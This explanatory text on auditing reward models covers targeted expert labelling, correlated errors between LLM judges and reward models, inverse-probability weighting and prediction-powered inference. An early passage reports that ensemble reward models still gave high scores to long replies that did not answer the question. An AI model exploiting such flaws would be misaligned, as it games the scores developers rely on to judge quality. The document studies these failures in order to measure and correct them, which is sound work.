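An ensemble is a set of reward models that differ only in random details of their training. Coste and colleagues trained five on identical data, varying only the random seed, and lowered the reward during optimization for outputs on which the five scores varied widely. In best-of-n selection, this prevented the drop in quality that usually comes late in optimization, though quality was measured by a larger reward model rather than by people. A wide spread means that the training data do not determine how good an output is. A narrow spread is weaker evidence, because all the members may have learned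 the same mistake. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built more varied ensembles by also changing the seed for pretraining, the first phase in which a language model learns from general text. The members of these ensembles disagreed more and the ensembles worked better, but every member still gave high scores to some long replies that did not answer the question.

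Lay raters and experts tend to disagree where a correct verdict takes specialist knowledge, for instance when a fluent answer recommends two drugs that interact badly. A reward model trained on lay preferences may be wrong in the same places. The auditor can't use this disagreement to choose which pairs experts label, because measuring it requires their labels, but can use it to design the next audit. If the two groups mostly differ over dosage, the next audit should make dosage questions a separate stratum.

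When experts disagree among themselves about a pair, the reward model's apparent error on it may come from the pair rather than the model. Suppose doctors would split evenly on 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs. If only one doctor judges each pair, any reward model, however good, would be marked wrong on about 500 of those 1,000, a third of all the errors in the example.

Contested pairs are common in ordinary preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair, and found that preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Over 75% of these disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, and the paper attributes most of them to individual preference rather than annotator error. Reward models distinguished poorly between contested pairs and clear ones. On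 pairs that most annotators had called a tie, one leading reward model gave its preferred answer a 76% chance of winning on average, compared with 84% where annotators clearly agreed. Doctors may disagree less about style, but they also have differences of preference, such as when to treat and when to wait.

Contested pairs also make judges look better than they are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tested judges on code summaries and commit messages. It found that when human raters disagree, comparing a judge with their pooled label often makes the judge appear to match or surpass the raters. An auditor should therefore report contested pairs separately. The 20 or so pairs that get a second expert label give a first estimate of how many pairs are contested.

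### What disagreement finds and misses

If the auditor spends all 200 labels on disagreements between the judge and the reward model, the experts will find about 110 reward-model errors, compared with 30 in a simple random sample. This is the better use of the budget for a developer who wants failures to study and repair. It can also help with rare failures, such as the 20 pairs with a dangerous drug interaction. A random sample has a 67% chance of missing all 20. If the judge gets all 20 right, they are all among the disagreements, and 200 labels there have an 88% chance of catching at least one. If the judge overlooks drug interactions too, the chance is zero because none of these pairs are among the disagreements.

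The disagreements contain 1,100 of the 1,500 errors, or 73%. The other 400 are pairs that the judge and reward model both get wrong. The error rate among disagreements is 55%, but to estimate the rate for the whole pool, an auditor must also label some of the pairs on which the two agree and weight the two groups.

The number of hidden errors depends on how often each model errs and how strongly their errors coincide. Let $p_R$ and $p_J$ be the error rates of reward model and judge, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, which is zero if they err independently. Then

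$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_R\,p_J + \rho\sqrt{p_R(1-p_R)\,p_J(1-p_J)}$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this identity for two models that accept the same false claim, but the identity holds for any two yes-or-no errors. In the example, independent errors would coincide on 1.95% of pairs. They actually coincide on 4%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.17. The table keeps the error rates at 15% and 13% and changes only the correlation.

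| Error correlation | Pairs where both are wrong | Disagreements | Reward-model errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 195 | 2,410 | 87% |
| 0.17 (the example) | 400 | 2,000 | 73% |
| 0.28 | 531 | 1,738 | 65% |
| 0.44 | 723 | 1,353 | 52% |

In the last row, an auditor who trusted the judge would report an error rate of 13.5%, close to the true 15%, even though the disagreements include barely half of the reward model's errors. A plausible disagreement rate is therefore no evidence that the errors lie among the disagreements. The disagreement rate is lower than the reward model's error rate whenever the reward model shares more than half of the judge's errors.

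### Why models make the same mistakes

The correlations in the lower rows are realistic. Language models are trained on much the same public text, and developers usually build reward models from language models, so the judge and the reward model can share a common misconception. Preference data can add shared biases, for instance toward long and confident answers. Some questions also have a wrong answer that looks better than the right one, so both may prefer it.

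*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company. A better judge makes fewer mistakes, but a good reward model may share a larger proportion of them. Using one model's answers to grade the others overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader.

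Models also tend to make the same errors in specialist fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Adding judges therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ran nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 response pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.44 (last row of the table). By a standard formula, $k$ judges with average correlation $\bar\rho$ are equivalent to $k/(1+(k-1)\bar\rho)$ independent judges, which is 2.0 here. On a separate test of whether one sentence follows from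 another, the judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. The other 681 items contained about 90% of the majority vote's errors, but flagging two thirds of the pool does little to narrow the search. The judges also disagreed more on items where people disagreed, so a disagreement stratum probably contains a higher proportion of contested pairs than the full pool.

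Choosing a judge from a different developer did little to reduce shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true-or-false claims. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Disagreement exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's errors, compared with 69% in the medical example. These were not reward models, but the results suggest that an auditor should consider a judge's accuracy before its developer.

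Contradictions can expose some shared errors without expert labels. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, each must have made a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, unlabelled verdicts can establish only such joint contradictions, because a consistent shared error can't be distinguished from agreement on the truth. A reward model that gives every answer a single score can't prefer A to B and also B to A, so this check would find nothing in the example. Measuring the 400 hidden errors therefore requires expert labels on pairs where the models agree.

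### An audit of the labels in HH-RLHF

A human label can also disagree with the labels of similar items. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (July 2026) used such disagreements to audit the test split of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. The split has 8,552 response pairs. For each pair, they found the 15 others with the most similar prompts. They measured how much a language model's probability for the human choice recorded for the original pair changed when the model was first given one of these neighbours as an example. They flagged the 450 pairs whose average change was most unusual for their neighbourhood, in either direction.

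Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most and judged whether either label was reversed. In one flagged pair, the human label favoured a reply advising someone who had been drinking to try driving as a test. Gemini judged the pair's own label wrong in 31.5% of flagged pairs, compared with 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs.

Faulty labels were 1.7 times as common among the flagged pairs (31.5%) as in the random group (18.4%). But if 18.4% holds for the whole split, about 1,570 labels are at fault, and the 450 flagged pairs contain only about 140 of them, or 9%.

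This audit checked labels rather than a reward model, and its arbiters were language models, with no human experts relabelling the pairs. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the task, they and Gemini all agreed on only 48% of the pairs. Gemini had confirmed 191 labels as faulty, but all three arbiters agreed on only 38 of those. Other models sided against the human label on 73% to 83% of the 191, though Song and colleagues concede that this may partly reflect what language models have in common. The figures show that the flag is better than chance at finding labels that Gemini rejects, but expert labels would be needed to establish how many of those are wrong.

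### Comparing two reward models

Labelling only disagreements is exactly right for one purpose, which is measuring the difference between two models' error rates. Suppose the company is considering replacing its current reward model, A, with a new one, B, and wants to know how much lower B's error rate is. If A and B prefer the same answer in a pair, they are either both right or both wrong by the expert's verdict, so the pair adds nothing to the difference. If they prefer different answers, one is right and the other is wrong.

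Let $d$ be the share of pairs that A and B rank differently, and $q$ the share of those on which B is right. The gap between their error rates is

$$d\,q - d\,(1-q) = d\,(2q-1)$$

Both models can score the whole pool, so the auditor can calculate exactly the share of pairs on which they disagree, $d$. Expert labels are needed only to estimate $q$, the share of those disagreements in which model B is right. If the models disagree on 12% of pairs and B is right on 60% of those, B's accuracy is higher by 0.12 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 2.4 percentage points.

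With all $n = 200$ labels drawn at random from the disagreements, the standard error is

$$2d\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}} = 0.24\sqrt{\frac{0.24}{200}} \approx 0.008$$

In a random sample of the whole pool, each pair contributes +1, −1 or, most often, 0, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-d^2(2q-1)^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1194}{200}} \approx 0.024$$

Targeted labels measure the gap with a standard error of 0.8 points, compared with 2.4 for random labels, because the two models rank only about 24 of the 200 random pairs differently. If the estimate equals the true gap, the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 4.0 points with targeted labels and from −2.4 to 7.2 with random ones. The random interval includes zero, so it doesn't establish which model is better. A random sample would need about 1,730 labels to be as precise as the targeted one. Testing each model on its own separate sample of 100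 pairs would raise the standard error to 4.9 points.

Auditors who plan such a comparison with a random sample can easily ask for too few labels. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines the common shortcut of calculating the sample size for two independent groups and then reducing it to account for the pairing. When the two models are close, this shortcut gives only about half the number of items needed.

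Random expert errors can shrink the measured gap but not reverse it. If experts mislabel 10% of pairs at random, B appears to be right on 58% of the disagreements instead of 60%, and the gap shrinks from 2.4 to 1.9 points. The principle also holds when errors are weighted by severity, because a dangerous mistake that both models make still cancels out.

The saving is larger when the models differ less often, and is roughly $1/d$ when they are closely matched. Strong selection reduces the saving. When Eisenstein and colleagues used pairs of reward models with different pretraining to each select the best of 16 outputs, the two selections differed more than half the time. At that rate, labelling only disagreements would cut the number of labels by less than half.

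The labels must come from a random sample of the disagreements, not from the most extreme ones. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately used the extremes. For every pairing of ten reward models, it took the ten response pairs on which the two models' scores conflicted most, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided which model was right. The ten models agreed with Claude on between 24.9% and 91.6% of their pairs. These percentages rank the models on their sharpest conflicts but don't measure their accuracy. The average is 49.9%, and it would be about 50% whether all ten models were excellent or terrible, because whenever two models prefer different answers, Claude agrees with one and not the other.

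Selecting extremes can also favour the wrong model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare image classifiers in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* They point out that if biased selection reverses the apparent gap between classifiers, more labels only make the wrong choice more certain. They likewise find that only items the classifiers label differently contribute to the variance of the gap. Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer developed a sampling method for comparing two models on a fixed labelling budget in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*.

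The labels used for this comparison do not measure how good either reward model is. On the 1,200 pairs that the models rank differently, A makes 720 errors and B makes 480. On the other 8,800, both could be right every time or wrong every time, so A's error rate could be anywhere from 7.2% to 95.2%, with B's always 2.4 points lower. A's true error rate in the example is 15%, which means that both models are wrong on 780 of the pairs they rank alike, but the experts' 200 verdicts would look the same if both were wrong on half of those 8,800 pairs.

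## The bias of targeted samples and the weights that remove it

Labelling only disagreements measures the gap between two reward models correctly, but it badly distorts a single model's error rate. In the example pool, the raw error rate in the sample averages 55% if all 200 labels go to disagreements. If the labels are split equally between the two strata, it averages 30%, still twice the true 15%.

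A larger budget doesn't remove the bias. With 2,000 labels split equally, the raw rate still averages 30%, and the interval around it is narrower. Even with 200 labels, an auditor who found 60 errors and applied the textbook formula would report an interval of 24% to 36%, which is well away from the true rate.

The size of the bias depends on the inclusion probability, which is the chance, fixed by the design, that a given item goes to an expert. Write $\pi_i$ for the inclusion probability of pair $i$, $\bar\pi$ for the average over the pool, and $y_i$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the reward model is wrong on the pair and 0 otherwise. For a sample of fixed size,

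$$\text{average raw error rate} - \text{true error rate} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\pi_i, y_i)}{\bar\pi}$$

Under the equal split, a disagreement pair has a 5% chance of selection and an agreement pair 1.25%, with an average of 2%. The covariance between selection chance and error is 0.003, and dividing it by the average chance of 0.02 gives a bias of 0.15, or 15 points. The bias is zero only if selection is unrelated to error, but targeting is meant to select errors more often.

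This bias arises in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which items people should label for training a model, but machine-learning researchers often ignore it. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) reviewed 15 highly cited papers that applied active learning to images with neural networks. Only two mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it. Leaving it uncorrected may do no harm in training. The neural networks in the paper's own experiments did as well or slightly better without the correction, because the bias partly cancelled the effect of overfitting. An audit has no overfitting to cancel, since the reward model is already fixed. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) applied the same kind of selection to test data, choosing images on which a classifier was unsure, and the unweighted average clearly overestimated the classifier's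 error.

### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests. The reference examination, such as a biopsy, is costly or invasive, so doctors perform it mainly on patients whose cheaper test was positive. In 1983, Begg and Greenes named the resulting distortion "verification bias" and published a correction for it.

*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) describes a hypothetical study of 1,000 people, 100 of them ill. The test is positive for 80 of the ill and 90 of the healthy, so its sensitivity (the share of ill people who test positive) is 80%. Doctors examine everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of the 830 who test negative. They find 80 ill people among the positives and 2 among the negatives they examine, so the sensitivity appears to be 80 out of 82, or 98%. The specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative)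 appears to be 47%, but it is 90%.

To correct the sensitivity, Begg and Greenes estimate the share of ill people separately for each test result and apply it to everyone with that result. Two of the 83 examined negatives are ill, so the estimate for all 830 is 20, and the corrected sensitivity is 80 out of 100, which is the right answer. Alonzo applies the correction to a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain. In that study, 62.5% of patients with a positive stress echocardiogram had the reference examination, compared with 6.9% of those with a negative one. The correction lowers the estimated sensitivity from 74.1% to 24.0%.

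In the audit, disagreement between the judge and the reward model corresponds to the cheap test, and the expert label corresponds to the biopsy. Disagreement exposes 73% of the reward model's errors, but under the equal split about 55 of the 60 errors found are disagreements, which would put the share at 92%. The error rates within each stratum need no correction, because the experts label a random sample of each.

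The correction assumes that only recorded information decided who was examined. If doctors also ordered the examination for patients who looked unwell, and nobody wrote that down, the corrected figures can be wrong. An auditor who lets a computer draw the pairs satisfies the assumption, unless experts return some pairs unlabelled. If a doctor skips the 20 hardest pairs, selection depends on difficulty, which was not recorded. The auditor can then calculate the error rate twice, counting all the skipped pairs first as errors and then as correct. Alonzo describes a similar method by Kosinski and Barnhart, which finds every sensitivity and specificity that the missing results would allow.

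Medical researchers have often overlooked the problem too. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

### Weighting by inverse probability

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general remedy in 1952. Each labelled item counts in proportion to one divided by its inclusion probability:

$$\hat p_{\text{HT}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in s} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

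Here $N$ is the size of the pool and $s$ is the set of labelled pairs. The weight $1/\pi_i$ is the number of pairs in the pool that a labelled pair represents. Under the equal split it is 20 for a disagreement pair and 80 for an agreement pair. The earlier sample had 53 errors among the disagreement pairs and 6 among the agreement pairs, so the estimate is (53 × 20 + 6 × 80) / 10,000, or 15.4%. This equals the stratified mean because all pairs in a stratum have the same probability of being labelled. The general formula also works if each pair has its own probability, for instance one that rises with the judge's confidence that the reward model is wrong.

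The proof that the estimate is unbiased takes one line. Let $I_i$ be 1 if pair $i$ goes to an expert and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of $I_i$ over repeated samples is $\pi_i$. Then

$$E\left[\hat p_{\text{HT}}\right] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{E[I_i]\,y_i}{\pi_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi_i\,y_i}{\pi_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

and the last expression is the true error rate. Nothing in the proof requires the auditor's suspicions to be right. A poor judge can make the estimate imprecise but not biased.

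The proof requires the auditor to know the inclusion probabilities of the labelled pairs, and every pair in the pool must have a probability above zero. Farquhar and colleagues show that if some items have no chance of selection, the estimate is too low by exactly those items' contribution to the pool's average. If all 200 labels go to disagreements, the weighted estimate averages 11%, because it misses the 400 errors among the agreement pairs. Weighting therefore turns an overestimate of 40 percentage points into an underestimate of 4, which no weight on the labelled pairs can correct.

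Weighting can improve precision as well as remove bias. Under the equal split, the raw error rate is biased and has a standard error of 2.7 points, while the weighted estimate is unbiased and has a standard error of 2.0 points. Farquhar and colleagues explain that when targeting works, the items most likely to be errors have high inclusion probabilities and therefore low weights, so the weighted outcomes vary less than the raw ones.

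### Dividing by the sum of the weights

A second version of the estimate, named after the statistician Jaroslav Hájek, divides by the sum of the weights in the sample instead of the known pool size:

$$\hat p_{\text{Hájek}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in s} y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i \in s} 1/\pi_i}$$

With fixed quotas in each stratum, the weights always add up to 10,000 and the two versions agree. The versions differ when the number of labels is left to chance. Suppose the computer selects each pair independently, with probability 5% for disagreement pairs and 1.25% for agreement pairs. The number of labels then averages 200 but varies by about 14 from draw to draw. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the error rate has a standard error of 2.3 points. But if the auditor uses the same formula to estimate the reward model's accuracy, the standard error is 7.9 points, and the two estimates may not add up to 100%.

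The reason is that most pairs are correct, so each extra agreement pair in a draw inflates the estimated number of correct pairs by 80. In Hájek's version, the denominator grows along with the numerator. Its standard error is about 2.3 points for both quantities, and its slight bias shrinks as the sample grows.

Simulations by Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, show the same pattern. They drew samples of 100 items and observed each outcome with a probability between 1% and 99%. When the outcome was common, with true rates of 60% to 90%, the typical error was about 18 percentage points for Horvitz-Thompson and 8 for Hájek. When it was less common, at 10% to 40%, the errors were about 11 and 9 points. A Bayesian estimate that did not use the inclusion probabilities did better than either, with an error of about 6 points in both cases. But selection in these simulations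 was unrelated to the outcome, so the weights only added noise. When Datta and Polson gave items that were more likely to be errors a higher chance of being observed, as targeting does, the Bayesian estimate became too high.

So the weights are useful only if the auditor's suspicions are related to the errors. Otherwise, the raw average is already unbiased and usually more precise than the weighted one. An auditor can rarely be sure in advance that the suspicions are unrelated to the errors, and dropping the weights after seeing both averages would introduce a new bias.

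### Samples without usable weights

Suppose the auditor ranks all 10,000 pairs by suspicion and sends the top 200 to the experts. The inclusion probability is 1 for those pairs and 0 for the other 9,800. If the experts find 150 errors, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is 150 out of 10,000, or 1.5%, and the Hájek estimate is 150 out of 200, or 75%. The first is at least a valid lower bound, because the pool contains every error the experts found. Neither estimate measures errors among the 9,800 pairs that had no chance of selection.

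A sample chosen by hand to look representative has a similar defect, because nobody can say how likely any pair was to be chosen, even if the auditor carefully balanced topics, lengths and difficulty. Whether the sample's error rate is close to the pool's then depends on the auditor's judgment, and no formula can give a margin of error for that.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest an easy way to fix selection by ranking. At each draw, the computer picks a pair at random from the whole remaining pool with a small probability, say 20%, and otherwise takes the most suspicious pair left. Every remaining pair then has a known, nonzero chance of being selected at each draw. Another option is to make the chance of selection rise smoothly with suspicion.

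An auditor can also use a model instead of weights. In *Active Surrogate Estimators*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) train a second model to predict the evaluated model's error on every item and report the average prediction. The experts' labels improve the second model, so the auditor can choose items by any rule, including a fixed ranking. In their experiments with image classifiers, this method was more accurate than weighting for the same number of labels, but they acknowledge that its theoretical guarantees are weaker. If the second model is wrong about a part of the pool where it has no labels, the procedure does not correct the error.

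*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, June 2026) chooses a whole subset instead of individual items. It estimates how closely a language-model judge's scores correlate with human scores when the budget allows only 5 to 50 human labels. The method draws 20 random subsets of the pool and calculates how well the judge correlates with several other language models in each. It then compares these correlations with those in the full pool, which are known because every model has scored every item. Human annotators label the subset with the closest match, and the correlation between the judge's scores and theirs in that subset is the estimate.

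Unell and colleagues tested this on 75 combinations of judge, dataset and rating criterion. The average error of *Metric Match* was 18.7% lower than that of a random subset, but it came closer to the truth in only 53.8% of single trials. These figures are compatible, because if errors follow a bell curve, a method whose errors are typically 18.7% smaller should come closer in only about 56% of single trials. At a budget of 50, *Metric Match* came closer in fewer than half of the single trials for two of the four correlation measures.

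*Metric Match* should lower the average error on data like these if subsets that misrepresent how the judge correlates with other models also tend to misrepresent how it correlates with people. On some datasets the method did worse than random selection, which Unell and colleagues attribute to a failure of this assumption. An auditor can't check the assumption without the human labels that the method is supposed to save. The method also deliberately gives up unbiasedness and provides no confidence interval.

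For an error rate, the same idea gives almost the same design as proportional stratified sampling. The quantity to match is the share of pairs on which the judge and reward model disagree, which can be computed without expert labels and is 20% in the example pool. The best match among 20 random samples of 200 would nearly always contain 39 to 41 disagreement pairs, and the proportional stratified sample contains 40. The stratified sample's standard error is 17% below that of a simple random sample. An auditor might as well draw the stratified sample directly, because it comes with a valid interval.

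### Weights for draws made one at a time

Some designs use the labels already collected to choose each new pair. For example, if those labels reveal several errors about drug dosage, the computer might raise the probability of selecting the remaining dosage pairs. A pair's overall inclusion probability then depends on labels the auditor would have seen in other draws, so the auditor can't calculate it, but does know the probability of each choice when it is made.

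Farquhar and colleagues derived weights that need only those probabilities. Suppose experts have already labelled $m-1$ pairs, and the computer draws the next one, $i_m$, from the remaining pairs with probability $q_m$. Consider the quantity

$$a_m = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{y_{i_m}}{q_m} + \sum_{t<m} y_{i_t}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is an unbiased estimate of the number of errors among the pairs not yet labelled, by the same argument as before. The second is the number of errors already found. Each $a_m$ is therefore an unbiased estimate of the pool's error rate, however the computer used the earlier labels.

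A plain average of the $a_m$ is unbiased too, but it gives too much weight to the early draws. Farquhar and colleagues therefore combine them unequally, so that the weight of a label averages 1 at every position in the sequence. Let $R_m = N-m+1$ be the number of pairs still without a label just before draw $m$. With $M$ labels in all, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\, y_{i_m}, \qquad v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{1}{R_m\,q_m} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{R_m-1}$$

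All the weights are 1 if every remaining pair is equally likely to be drawn, because $q_m$ is then $1/R_m$ and the bracket is zero. They are also all 1 if the experts label the entire pool. In the example, if each disagreement pair is four times as likely to be drawn as each agreement pair, a disagreement pair has a 1 in 4,000 chance of being drawn first and a weight of 0.41, while an agreement pair has a 1 in 16,000 chance and a weight of 1.59. An error in an agreement pair therefore counts almost four times as much as an error in a disagreement pair, which is about the same ratio as under the equal split.

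Kossen and colleagues applied these weights, previously used in training, to evaluation in *Active Testing*, and showed that the corrected estimates were unbiased even when the selection rule changed after each label. The weights don't correct other formulas. For example, a stratified mean whose quotas depend on earlier labels can be biased, as a later section explains. Kossen and colleagues' 2022 paper also points out a practical weakness of the weights. Each weight reflects the selection probability at the time of the draw, so if an error is drawn early, when little information was available and its probability was set very low, its label keeps a large weight to the end.

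### Basu's elephants

Large weights can make an unbiased estimate useless. *The Circus Example* (Basu, 1971) illustrates this with an invented story. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but is willing to weigh only one. Three years earlier, an elephant called Sambo had the average weight of the herd, and the trainer believes he still does. The owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this isn't random sampling, and they compromise by giving Sambo a selection probability of 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants a probability of 1/4,900.

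The draw selects Sambo, so the Horvitz-Thompson formula gives an estimated total of 100/99 times Sambo's weight, barely more than the weight of one elephant. If the draw had selected the big elephant Jumbo, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

Suppose each of the 50 elephants weighs 4 tonnes, so the herd weighs 200. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate is 4.04 tonnes with probability 99% and 19,600 tonnes with probability 1%. It averages exactly 200 tonnes, but its standard error is about 1,950 tonnes. Horvitz-Thompson works well when inclusion probabilities are roughly proportional to the quantity being measured, but here Sambo had 99% of the selection probability and only 2% of the herd's weight.

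Hájek's version gives the owner's answer of 200 tonnes whichever elephant is weighed, because dividing by the sum of the weights cancels the inclusion probability. Datta and Polson recount that Hájek, in his reply to Basu, also proposed using the old records. He would estimate the herd's present total weight by multiplying its total three years ago by the ratio of the selected elephant's present weight to its weight then. If Jumbo is 5% heavier than he was, the herd is presumably 5% heavier too.

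### An over-targeted audit

A few heavily weighted labels can make an unbiased estimate imprecise. Suppose the auditor is so confident in the judge that 190 of the 200 labels go to disagreements and only 10 to agreements. Every pair's selection probability is known and above zero, so the weighted estimate is unbiased. But each label from the agreement stratum now represents 800 pairs, compared with 10.5 for a disagreement label. The standard error is 5.6 points, which a simple random sample could match with 41 labels.

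The standard error that the auditor reports is usually much smaller, because the ten agreement labels probably contain no errors:

| Errors among the 10 agreement labels | Probability | Typical estimate | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 11% | 0.7 points |
| 1 | 32% | 19% | 8.0 points |
| 2 | 7% | 27% | 10.7 points |

In the first row, the agreement stratum appears to have no errors and no variance, so the usual formula counts only the uncertainty about the disagreements. The auditor reports an error rate of 11% with an interval of 9.6% to 12.4%, and can't tell from the result that it is wrong. Over repeated samples, the nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 40% of the time. Hájek's version doesn't help, because the quotas are fixed and the weights already add up to the size of the pool.

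An exact calculation for the small stratum does show the problem. When ten labels contain no errors, the one-sided 95% bound behind the rule of three still allows an error rate of up to 26% among the agreement pairs. The error rate of the whole pool could therefore be as high as about 32%.

The same thing happens in medicine when few patients with negative tests get the reference examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a hypothetical screening study of 500 patients. Of the 400 with normal images, 40 have a biopsy. The corrected sensitivity is 77% if two of those biopsies find disease, 87% if one does, and 100% if none does. They also found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case among the women examined would have reduced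 it to 70%.

Cronin and Vickers found in simulations that the distribution of reference examinations can matter more than their number. They simulated studies of 5,000 people and estimated the area under the curve, which measures how well a test separates the ill from the healthy. When 10% of people had the reference examination, mostly those with high test results, the nominal 95% interval covered the true value 77% of the time. Coverage was 93% when the same number of examinations was spread more evenly across test results, and 67% when 60% of people were examined but almost none of those with low results.

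### Limiting the weights

The simplest protection is a minimum inclusion probability. Kossen and colleagues keep each item's probability of selection at every draw to at least a fifth of its probability under uniform sampling. In the example, that rule would reserve at least 32 of the 200 labels for agreement pairs. If the other 168 went to disagreements, the standard error would be 3.2 points, and the 32 agreement pairs would still have a 19% chance of containing no errors. With only 200 labels, a minimum of half the uniform probability seems wiser. It reserves 80 labels for agreement pairs, which lowers the standard error to 2.2 points and the chance of finding no errors among them to under 2%.

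A minimum sample size for each stratum also limits how much the variance can increase if the suspicions are wrong. When every stratum gets at least half of its proportional quota, the variance is at most twice that of proportional sampling, whatever the true error rates. With a minimum of one fifth, it could be up to five times as large.

Another way to limit the weights is to reserve part of the budget for a simple random sample. An auditor could draw 100 pairs from the whole pool, of which about 20 would be disagreements, and then spend the other 100 labels on further disagreements drawn at random. Combining the two parts by stratum gives about 120 disagreements and 80 agreements, almost the same design as a minimum of one half. The simple random sample also gives a valid estimate by itself, with a standard error of 3.6 points, which is useful if someone later doubts the weights.

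The auditor can combine the reserved sample with hand-picked pairs by treating those pairs as a stratum that the experts label completely and drawing the random sample from the rest of the pool. Suppose the experts find 80 errors in the 100 most suspicious pairs and 14 in a random 100 of the other 9,900. The estimated error rate is (80 + 0.14 × 9,900) / 10,000, or 14.7%, with an interval of roughly 8% to 21%. The hand-picked pairs reduce the standard error only from 3.6 points to 3.5, but they give the developers 80 errors to study, whereas another 100 random pairs would have yielded about 15.

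The audit should report those 80 errors as a count, describe how the auditor chose the pairs, and keep the errors separate from the estimated error rate. The 80% failure rate among hand-picked pairs depends on the search as much as on the reward model. If the company repeated the search with a better judge, the rate might rise to 90% without any change in the reward model.

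## Prediction-powered inference with expert and cheap labels

The designs so far have mostly used the judge's verdicts to decide which pairs the experts label. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also uses the verdicts in the estimate. The auditor treats them as predictions of where the reward model is wrong, averages the predictions over the whole pool, and uses the expert labels to measure how far off that average is. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method under this name, with examples from astronomy, ecology and protein research.

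### Building the estimate

Let $f_i$ be the predicted error for pair $i$. If the predictor is the judge's verdict, $f_i$ is 1 when the judge disagrees with the reward model and 0 when it agrees. The average of $f_i$ over the example pool is exactly 20%. For the $n$ pairs in the expert sample $s$, the auditor can also calculate the gap between the expert's verdict and the prediction, $y_i - f_i$. The gap is −1 for a false alarm, +1 for an error that the judge missed, and 0 otherwise. The PPI estimate adds the average gap to the average prediction:

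$$\hat p_{\text{PPI}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i}_{\text{predicted error rate}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in s}(y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction}}$$

The random sample used earlier for post-stratification had 26 errors among 48 disagreement pairs and 8 among 152 agreement pairs. The judge therefore raised 22 false alarms and missed 8 errors, so the average gap is (8 − 22)/200, or −7 points. The estimate is 20% − 7%, or 13%.

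The estimate is unbiased because the average gap in a random sample equals, over repeated draws, the average gap in the pool:

$$E[\hat p_{\text{PPI}}] = \bar f + (\bar y - \bar f) = \bar y$$

The pool's average prediction, $\bar f$, cancels, leaving the true error rate, $\bar y$. A bad judge therefore doesn't bias the estimate, even if its predictions are random.

The argument holds only if the labelled pairs are a random sample of the pool. If all 200 labels went to disagreements, the average gap would be −45 points and the estimate would average −25%, which is impossible for an error rate. If the labels were split equally between the two strata, the estimate would average 0%. Dividing each gap by the pair's inclusion probability, as in the Horvitz-Thompson formula, restores the correct average. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives a weighted version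 like this for surveys.

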